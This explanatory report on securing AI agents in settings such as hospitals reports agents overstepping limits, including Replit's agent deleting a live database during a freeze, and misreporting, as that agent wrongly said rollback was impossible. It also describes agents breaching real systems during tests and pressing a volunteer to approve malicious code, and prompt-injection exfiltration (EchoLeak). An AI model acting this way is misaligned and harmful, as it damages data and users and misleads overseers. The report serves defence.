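Reddy and Gujral call this the first real-world exploit of its kind, but the researchers who found it are the only people known to have used it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, a claim outsiders cannot verify. The email could also instruct Copilot not to mention the email, so a victim would have seen nothing suspicious.

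Willison (2025) notes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that similar attacks had already worked on a dozen products. All of them combined access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft, and restricting an assistant's permissions also limits the damage from agents that exceed their task without an attacker. These measures do not prevent every harm from injection, because an attack can hurt a patient without any data leaving the hospital. *Medical LLMs exposed to prompt injection risks* reports a simulation in which injected instructions led commercial models to recommend unsafe or contraindicated treatment.

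### Filters and trained resistance

The most common defence is a filter that examines documents before the model reads them and removes anything that looks like an injected instruction. Developers usually test filters on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for AI agents. It contains 97 simulated user tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, and 27 goals that an attacker might pursue. The supplied attack texts never change, so a filter can score well by recognising their wording.

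Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, replaced the fixed texts with an attacker that adapts. A language model wrote an injection, learned only how often it had worked, and had six rounds to improve it. The researchers tried this against ten defences. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
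|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters documents | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters documents | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters documents | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan based on the user's request, and checks documents for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Without a defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so the filters did reduce the danger. PIGuard and ProtectAI also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless content that the agents needed. The choice of model can make a defence look better than it is. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so a supplier that tested its filter on that model could report almost perfect protection even if the filter did nothing.

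Filters did worst when the user let a document decide what the agent should do, such as by asking it to complete every task on an online to-do list. PIGuard let through 54.2% of adaptive attacks on such requests, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. An injected instruction can pass as another item on the list, so the filter has nothing unusual to detect. Another such request would be "Deal with this morning's referral letters."

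Developers can also train the model to prioritize instructions from the provider and the user over anything in a document. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports testing this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with the easiest *AgentDojo* tasks. Attack success fell from 4.24% to 0.91% with one form of training and to zero when the researchers added a second. But without this training, the model completed only about a quarter of its users' tasks during attacks, and a model that struggles with its user's instructions will often fail at the attacker's too. The benchmark may explain part of that low completion rate because, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), some *AgentDojo* injections overwrite information the task requires, such as the contents of a bill the agent has to pay, making the task impossible.

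Nasr and colleagues tested both approaches against much stronger attackers, who had ample computing power and sometimes full access to the model. These attackers got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Few criminals will have such resources to use against one hospital, but they may not need them, because Ma and colleagues' attacker required only a rented language model and some feedback on which attempts had worked.

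### Separating commands from data

Filters and training both rely on software recognising an attack. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a design meant to keep an agent safe even when a model has been fooled. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL works.

Suppose a hospital clerk asks an assistant to send a discharge summary to the address in a family doctor's letter. One language model sees only the clerk's request and writes a short program to read the letter, find the address and send the summary there. Conventional software runs the program, and a second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the letter and extracts the address. If the letter contains a hidden instruction to send ten other patients' records, it may mislead the second model, but that model cannot add a step to the program.

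The letter could still contain a false address. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and the software checks these labels against a set of rules before it acts. The hospital might have a rule that discharge summaries go only to addresses in its own directory. Someone has to write these rules, and a badly written one will either let an attack through or block legitimate work.

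The rules turn out to matter a great deal. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model with the rules switched off. With the rules on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, and the one with the largest loss of completed tasks on four of five models. With no attack under way, agents completed these shares of their *AgentDojo* tasks:

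| Model | Without a defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 28% |

Both models are small, and a stronger one might write better programs and lose less performance. Still, a hospital would probably turn the protection off if its assistant failed at nearly three-quarters of its tasks.

Newer designs may interfere less with an agent's work. Ma and colleagues tested one called ROPE, which also tracks where data comes from, and another called Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use for a given request. Each reduced the share of completed *AgentDojo* tasks by at most seven percentage points. Ma also led the development of ROPE, so its result needs independent confirmation. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents using GPT-4o-mini completed 7% of tasks with Progent, compared with about 47% without a defence. A hospital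 would therefore have to measure how much a defence reduces task completion in its own work.

Even a strict separation of commands from data fails when a user tells the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, because the user has made the file a source of commands. *The LLMbda Calculus* traces one of the two injections counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation to such a request. The other was a scoring error. The agent had quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's text, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

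### Why a 1% success rate is not low

A defence that stops 99% of attacks sounds strong, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attack attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At the 28% success rate that the adaptive attack achieved against PIGuard, three attempts give about the same chance. A group of hospitals that expected 10,000 attempts a year, and wanted at most a 1% chance that any of them succeeded, would need to keep the success rate per attempt to about one in a million.

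Real attempts are rarely independent. An identical email sent to 100 employees may fool the assistant every time or never, so the chance of at least one success is much lower than the 63% calculated for independent attempts. An attacker who rewrites the email after each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts. The hospital can also learn from failed attacks, such as by blocking a sender after the first injection it detects, but only if someone reviews the emails the filter has stopped.

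Small tests cannot establish that an attack's success rate is low enough. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The percentages for the trained Llama model suggest that its test had about 330 trials. Zero successes in that many trials are compatible with a true rate of just under 1%, even for attacks that do not adapt.

### Reporting a vulnerability

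A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The person who finds one normally tells the provider privately and publishes the details after the repair, because publishing earlier would show attackers how to exploit it. This process took about five months for EchoLeak. An incident report describes something that has already happened. It often comes from the deployer and goes to an authority or the people affected, who may need it within days. Laws on cyber incidents set their own deadlines.

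One flaw can require both kinds of report. If an attacker had used EchoLeak to steal a hospital's records in March 2025, the hospital would have had an incident to report while Microsoft was still fixing the flaw. The hospital would have had to explain what was lost without revealing how to repeat the theft. As far as anyone knows, no such theft occurred, so EchoLeak was a hazard, not an incident, under the OECD's definitions.

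Security researchers record flaws in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each one a number. EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711. The copy of its entry at GCVE, another vulnerability catalogue, names the vendor, the product and a page with further details, but gives only a dash for the affected version. Hospital staff can compare the version number in an entry with the one on their machines if the hospital installs the software itself, but not if the software is a service that runs on Microsoft's servers. SC Media gives EchoLeak's severity score as 9.3 out of 10, which measures the damage an attacker could do, not the damage already done.

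MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base from the US research organisation MITRE, covers methods of attack rather than flaws in particular products. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a structured account of attackers' goals, techniques and procedures against AI systems. A security team could go through it when listing failure modes, to find attacks it hadn't considered.

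None of these sources can show how common attacks are. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one analysis that counted 500 attacks in an ATLAS dataset and another, based on ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, that found 89 real-world scenarios. They also counted only 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports on the public pages of the AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project. Ezell and colleagues point out that incident databases rely mostly on public information, so they usually lack the records of an agent's activity that would help explain how an injection succeeded. A hospital that doesn't keep such records itself may be unable to tell whether a known flaw caused a leak.

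## Limiting what AI agents can do without instruction

An AI agent can cause harm in a hospital even if nobody attacks it and all its software works as designed. The person who assigns a task specifies a result, such as a shorter waiting list, and the agent works out the steps. These may include steps that the person would have forbidden if they had thought of them, and the agent's account may permit them all.

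The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, describes a case in which a user wanted places in gym classes and an AI assistant changed the gym's booking system without approval to reserve them outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The agency calls this specification gaming, which means achieving the stated objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. The consequence at a gym is a missed class, but the same action on a hospital waiting list could delay a cancer diagnosis.

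### Four recorded cases

In July 2025, a coding agent from the US company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page also mentions fabricated test results and fake data. Much of this account comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

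When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model generates such an explanation afterwards, as it would any other answer. The role of permissions is clearer, because the freeze was only an instruction and the agent still had access to the live database.

In the second case, in June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. A statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked the agent from some data, but the agent got in anyway. According to OpenAI's notification to the government, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the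 model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted data or kept its access.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". The agent was allowed to use the internet, but that permission did not cover the non-public files. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, although officials took the portal offline.

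After OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar incidents involving its own models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They had also been told that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

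The most serious harm came from four runs against one organisation, in which Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to reach more of its systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

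Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. That seems fair for the connection nobody knew about, and OpenAI reports that one of its own models also reached a real website through a misconfigured test at Irregular. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued the attack in all four of its runs after its written reasoning eventually identified the target as real. The research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

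The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, across seven models, of exercises in which agents tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer into approving it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects.

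One model accounted for most of the actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the test rates do not carry over to products

AISI's figures come to 8% of all runs, or 21% of runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic's come to about one run in 23,500. AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but much of the difference probably comes from what each organisation counted. AISI counted any action outside the test's scope, in runs with an open internet connection. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, out of all the runs in which a model could have obtained internet access.

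Neither rate predicts how often a product will exceed its task. Both organisations told the agents to break into something and ran them without classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the task description made it look as if no permitted solution existed. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

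Willison (2026) finds AISI's result entirely unsurprising, given the open connection and missing filters. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, but reports that in some runs the agent went outside the test even when it had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. The faulty task descriptions therefore can't fully explain the behaviour.

Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did, but gives no test results to support this. Products carry their own risk because they often work directly on data that other people depend on, as the gym assistant and Replit's agent did. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively.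 The catalogue can't show how often this happens in products, because nobody has counted the tasks that agents completed without trouble.

### The permissions a scheduling agent needs

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to fill cancelled cardiology appointments and tells it to keep the average wait as short as possible. To save time, the IT department gives it the booking manager's login, which lets it read every patient's record, change or delete any entry in any clinic, and message anyone. The password never expires, and the agent's computer has an open internet connection.

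The waiting list has 4,000 patients. Removing those who have waited longest would shorten the average wait at once, and the agent's login allows it. If the agent removed everyone, restoring them by hand at ten minutes each would take staff about 667 hours. Some patients might be delayed by weeks before anyone noticed.

Least privilege is the practice of giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The hospital would create a separate account for the agent and go through the tasks one at a time:

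| Task | Permission it needs | Worst error with the manager's login | Worst error after restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find empty slots | Read the cardiology calendar, without patient names | Records of every patient leak to an outside website | A slot stays empty |
| Offer a slot | Read the waiting list and send a fixed message to the contact details on file, at most 40 times an hour | Thousands of patients receive someone else's diagnosis | Forty patients an hour get a wrong offer until a clerk steps in |
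| Book a slot | Add an entry to an empty routine slot | New bookings overwrite old ones in every clinic | Patients get unsuitable times, which clerks have to change |
| Move an appointment | Propose a move for a clerk to approve | Urgent appointments move back by months | A clerk approves a bad move |
| Take a patient off the list | Propose a removal for a clerk to approve | All 4,000 patients disappear from the list | A clerk approves a wrong removal, which staff can reverse for 90 days |
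| Report unused slots | Read last night's copy of the calendar | A wrong command wipes the live calendar | The report is wrong |

Someone has to draw up this list and revise it whenever the agent's work changes. If the hospital adds a second clinic, staff will be tempted to give the agent the manager's login again for a week and may then forget to revoke it.

Narrow permissions also do not correct a badly chosen goal. An agent allowed only to fill empty routine slots could still give them to the patients with the longest recorded waits, including some who no longer need an appointment, while sicker patients wait. The hospital could make the booking system accept only the patient doctors have ranked next, but it would then lose some of the flexibility it bought the agent for.

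### Credentials and network access

A credential is a password or digital key that gives access to a system. A short-lived one might work for 15 minutes and only for the cardiology calendar, so an agent that keeps running after its task ends soon loses access. A short lifetime would not have saved Lemkin's database, because a deletion takes seconds. It also adds little protection if the agent can renew the key without a check. If lifetimes are very short, bookings stop whenever the service that issues the keys breaks down.

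Giving the agent its own account also lets staff cut it off without locking out the booking manager, but they have to cut it off from every service it can reach. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can reach several connected services, ExecutiveGov reports. They wanted more work on how to withdraw an agent's credentials.

A network allowlist blocks an agent from contacting any address not on the list. The scheduling agent needs only the booking system and the message service, so a strict list would cause the hospital very little inconvenience. A working block on outside connections would also have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents.

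Allowlists help less when a task requires internet access. OpenAI's agent was researching public spending, and a list that included the Medicare portal would have let the agent reach it. AISI's agents needed to download tools, which often come from GitHub, where one of the agents tried to plant code. For such work, an organisation needs rules about what the agent may do at each address, such as downloading files but not posting messages. AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber tests and now requires a reason for each grant of internet access. OpenAI has added an alarm for unexpected internet use, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), but an alarm may sound only after the agent has acted.

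### Separate systems, reversible actions and approval

After the deletion, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on unfinished software would not touch customers' data. The hospital could test its agent on a copy of the booking system filled with invented patients. Real records would make the test more realistic, but the hospital would then have a second set of confidential data to protect. Somebody also has to check that the two systems are separate. In one of Anthropic's tests, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the open connection let the model reach the real site.

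The scheduling agent will eventually have to work on the live system, but the hospital can make many of its actions there reversible. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that Replit's rollback function had worked, although the agent had told him it would not. Staff should therefore be able to restore data from copies the agent cannot alter, without relying on its advice. Keeping the records of removed patients in an archive for 90 days costs little beyond storage.

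Some actions are reversible only for a while. A clerk can put a patient back in an old slot until the agent gives that slot to someone else, so the booking system should hold the old slot until the clerk approves the move. Messages could wait in a queue for ten minutes before they go out. But if a patient with heart failure misses six weeks of treatment, restoring the database will not undo the harm.

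The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly when other users may be affected. Requiring approval for every action would defeat the purpose of a hospital's scheduling agent. Suppose the agent makes 200 changes a day, of which 170 are bookings in empty slots, 20 are moves and 10 are removals. At two minutes each, a clerk would need 6 hours and 40 minutes to check them all, but only an hour to check the moves and removals, which are the hardest to undo. If the clerk checked only those, the hospital would have to accept some bad bookings, and the clerk might still approve a mistaken move or removal.

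The booking system must enforce the approval, because an instruction only changes what the agent is likely to do. Replit's agent had instructions not to proceed without a person's consent, but it still had the access to proceed. Removing a permission changes what the agent's account can do. Instructions are still worth giving, since they take almost no effort to write. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated clearly which systems were in scope, and AISI had not told its agents to keep away from real people.

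### How well these measures have been tested

Staff can check a simple restriction by logging in to the agent's account and trying to delete a patient's record. It is much harder to find out how often an agent would get round the restriction, or how much useful work the hospital would lose.

The closest measurements come from Ma and colleagues, who tested Progent, the defence that restricts which tools an agent may use for each request. They tested it against injected instructions, so they did not measure how often it would stop an agent that exceeds its task when there is no attacker. Restricting tools can also make agents less useful, since agents completed far fewer open-ended tasks with Progent than without a defence.

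NIST and its partner agencies draw on established cybersecurity practice for least privilege, allowlists and computers that staff discard after each task. The case made here for short-lived credentials, separate test systems, backups and approval also rests on engineering experience. Much of that experience comes from human users and conventional software, but an agent may try far more routes than a person would, as the scan of 9,000 targets suggests. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

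The four incidents do not show how much each measure helps, because in none of them was the same agent run with and without it. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its isolated machines, so that incident did not test whether the isolation would have worked. OpenAI's models did escape an isolated test environment before the Hugging Face breach. A hospital should therefore plan for any single restriction to fail. For example, if the scheduling agent gets past the network allowlist, it will do much less damage with an account that never had access to patients' medical records.

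## Testing, operating limits and backup before the system goes into use

Staff can check in a minute whether the scheduling agent's account can delete a patient's record. Estimating how often the stroke triage tool will attach a result to the wrong patient takes longer, because someone has to run the tool on many scans and count the mix-ups. They then have to decide whether the count is low enough to switch the tool on.

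### How many failure-free uses are enough

Suppose the tool has handled 300 scans without a mix-up. It may never make one, but a tool that makes one mix-up per 200 scans on average would also get through 300 without any about 22% of the time.

If the tool fails with probability *p* on each scan, and the scans are independent, the chance of *n* scans without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, find the highest plausible failure rate by setting this chance equal to the risk of error that the investigator accepts. With a 5% risk:

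(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 clean scans. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 clean scans, which would take 600 days at 50 scans a day. If one mix-up occurs, the upper bound rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of scans, and the hospital needs about 47,000 scans.

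The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run with so few failures would happen at most 5% of the time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It does not mean that the tool is 95% likely to be safe.

Many devices reach the market on much less evidence. Lin and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Fewer than half of the summaries included a sample size, and the median among those was 300. Even if a device made no errors on 300 scans, its true error rate could still be 1%, or one error every two days at a hospital that does 50 scans a day.

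Testing alone can't provide enough evidence about the rarest and worst failures. Zhao and colleagues give a fatality rate of one in ten billion miles as an example of what driverless cars might have to achieve. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 billion miles without a death to show that its cars met that rate. Waymo, one of the main developers, had driven just over 20 million miles when they wrote.

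### When 30,000 tests are worth less than 30,000

The rule assumes independent tests. If the 30,000 scans came from 3,000 patients with ten scans each, and the tool matches a patient's name once per visit, the hospital has only about 3,000 independent tests and a bound of 1 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops reliability claims for cases where one test result may depend on another.

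A good overall figure can also hide a poorly tested group. If only 300 of the 30,000 scans came from patients transferred from other hospitals, whose identity numbers have a different format, the bound for those patients is still 1%. In drug safety, the rule can also give an upper limit for a single age or gender group, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

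Developers can also weaken the evidence by restarting the count after a failure. Suppose a tool fails on average once in 10,000 scans, and after each failure the developer makes a repair that doesn't lower the failure rate, then starts again from zero. Each attempt has a 5% chance of reaching 30,000 clean scans, so after 14 attempts the developer has probably reached that number at least once. A hospital should therefore ask how many test runs there were as well as how the last one went.

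Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next use of a system will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The classical estimate of this chance is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of uses. If 12 kinds have each occurred once in 10,000 sessions, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 0.12%. The upper bound stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop testing. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than a simple correction of the classical method. It still depends on someone judging which failures are of the same kind, and a small chance of a new failure is not reassuring if that failure could be fatal.

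### Counting what engineers already know

A hospital may need fewer than thirty thousand tests if it already has good reasons to trust the tool. In Bayesian methods, assessors use such reasons to state a degree of confidence before testing, then update it with the test results. But they can reach almost any conclusion by choosing a convenient initial level of confidence, especially when the tests produce no failures.

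Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, and the method derives the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with that statement. In this example, their formula gives 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000 after about 17,300 uses without a failure. An assessor who was only 50% sure would need about 32,700, slightly more than under the rule of three. The reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior confidence, so the assessor needs to be able to explain where the 80% came from.

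### What happens to the evidence after a change

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software, and that carrying results over from earlier versions is probably not feasible for machine-learning components because the models are so hard to explain. A provider that updates the triage tool every month would then never have enough evidence, because a hospital with 50 scans a day collects only about 1,500 scans per version, which gives a bound of 1 in 500 on the failure rate.

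A change of setting raises the same problem even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) argues for giving partial credit to evidence from the earlier setting. Its example is a driverless car that has operated safely in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so the paper assumes 90% confidence that summer is no worse. It also assumes 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios.

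Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. This ratio is calculated, not measured, and would change with the assumptions. The example also covers only a move to conditions that are probably easier. A hospital that extends its tool from suspected strokes to every head scan can't assume that the new cases will be easier. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

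### Do manufacturers recall tested devices less often?

Most AI medical devices in the US enter the market through the 510(k) route. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, this route requires a manufacturer to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, but does not require prospective tests of whether the new device works in patients. Some manufacturers do clinical studies anyway, so devices with and without such studies can be compared.

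Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| All devices | 903 | 43 | 4.8% |

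Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. Testing may not explain this gap, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of the software-only devices. Hardware can crack, overheat or lose power, and a clinical study of the software would not prevent that. If devices with hardware are also less likely to have a study, hardware faults could account for much of the gap between devices with and without one.

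Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without one. After adjustment, the risk was therefore about a third higher without a study, rather than three times as high. The 95% intervals are wide, at 1.2% to 12.7% with a study and 1.6% to 16.8% without one, so the data are compatible with no benefit. Ren and colleagues nevertheless suggest that clinical evidence could reduce the risk.

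An earlier study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), found a stronger association. Among the 950 devices it examined, the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for those without clinical validation. But the odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded manufacturers. A stock market listing cannot itself cause a software error, so it must be a proxy for something else, such as the kind of product or how many hospitals use it. Lee and colleagues suggest pressure from investors to launch early. A lack of clinical validation could also be a proxy, and the analysis did not adjust for hardware.

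Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because they happen only when someone notices a fault and the manufacturer acts on it. A company that pays for a clinical study may also watch its products more closely afterwards and recall more of them, which would hide some of the benefit of testing. The studies may also be weak. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which supplied the recall data for the 903 devices, reports that details of the study design were available for only four of the 13 recalled devices that had a study.

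There is still a good case for longer testing before sale. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. Longer trials might have revealed some of the underlying faults before the devices were sold.

### Operating limits

Tests cover only certain conditions, so one way to keep their results relevant is to use the system only in those conditions. Operating limits are the stated conditions under which a system may run. For vehicles, engineers call them the operational design domain. The triage tool's limits might be adults with suspected stroke, two scanner models, scans taken at this hospital, and version 2.3 of the software.

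An operating limit works best if software enforces it. The tool can read the scanner's model from the file and refuse scans from models outside the limit, displaying "not analysed". But it can check whether a doctor suspected a stroke only if the order form records this. If the form doesn't, the hospital would have to add the question or rely on staff to remember the limit, which they are liable to forget if they never see it.

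A vehicle can cross an operating limit within seconds. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an example in which the set of operating conditions includes dry city streets in daylight, junctions with traffic lights and speeds of 10 to 15 metres per second. In the paper's invented log, a car leaves this set by accelerating from 14.9 to 15.1 metres per second and is back inside it at the next reading. The car therefore has to check its limits continuously and have a safe response for when it crosses one that matters.

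Narrow limits also have a drawback. If the hospital excludes transferred patients because the tests included only 300 of them, it avoids some mix-ups but loses the tool's help with people who may have come by ambulance because their stroke was severe. It could instead collect more scans from transferred patients before widening the limit to include them.

### Silent running and a limited start

In silent running, the system processes live data but nobody acts on its output. The triage tool would analyse every scan and log the result, while the radiologists work through their list as before. This lets the hospital test the tool with its own patients, scanners and network, without a mix-up in the log harming anyone.

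Silent running also makes it easier to tell whether the system was right, because the output changes nothing and staff can compare it with what happened next. If a driverless car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad point out that someone then has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and that such reconstructions depend on a model. The updated Epic sepsis model was not running silently when it was studied, so staff saw the alerts and may have acted on them.

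The log should record what kind of failure occurred, because a monitor that brakes without reason has very different consequences from one that misses a pedestrian. Salako and Muhammad found that when records omit this detail, even assessors who try to use them cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

A group of 20 hospitals could collect 30,000 scans in a month of silent running instead of 600 days. But if each hospital has its own system for identifying patients, a fault at one may not exist at the others. Each hospital would contribute only 1,500 scans, which supports a bound of 1 in 500 for that hospital alone.

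Silent running can't show how people will react to the tool. Radiologists may trust unflagged scans too much, and the stroke team may stop hurrying after a week of false alarms. To find out, the hospital has to let staff use the output, and it can limit the harm by starting with one ward or site. Salako and Muhammad cite research that ties each stage to the evidence from the last one. After 3,000 uses without a failure, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure is about 3% over the next 30 uses and about 95% over the next 3,000, so a cautious hospital would extend the trial in small steps.

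### Backup by a simpler controller

Since testing rarely rules out a dangerous failure, designers often add a backup that takes over when the AI goes wrong. Salako and Muhammad describe a common design for vehicles. A main channel, usually built with machine learning, proposes how to steer and brake, and a checker approves or rejects each proposal. After a rejection, control can pass to a fallback that brings the vehicle to a low-risk state.

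Zhao and colleagues note that the safety functions can be fairly simple, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, and may not need machine learning. Engineers can then verify them with conventional methods, which may also provide the prior confidence that reduces the amount of testing.

Suppose an AI system adjusts the chlorine dose in a town's drinking water to save chemicals. A simple controller with its own sensor keeps the dose between two fixed values, and switches to a standard dose if the AI sends nothing for a minute. An engineer can test each of these rules separately. With these rules, the town sometimes uses more chlorine than it needs. As long as the controller and its sensor work, no AI error can push the dose outside the range, though the AI can still choose a poor dose within it.

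A backup also needs a safe state to switch to. A car can usually stop at the roadside, although not in a tunnel with traffic behind it. A waterworks can't just stop, because it has to keep supplying water. If the triage tool fails, radiologists go back to reading scans in the order they used before, which works only if the hospital still has enough radiologists.

### Why two channels may fail together

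Redundancy means having a second channel that can do the job if the first one fails. If each channel fails 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%), or once in 10,000 uses.

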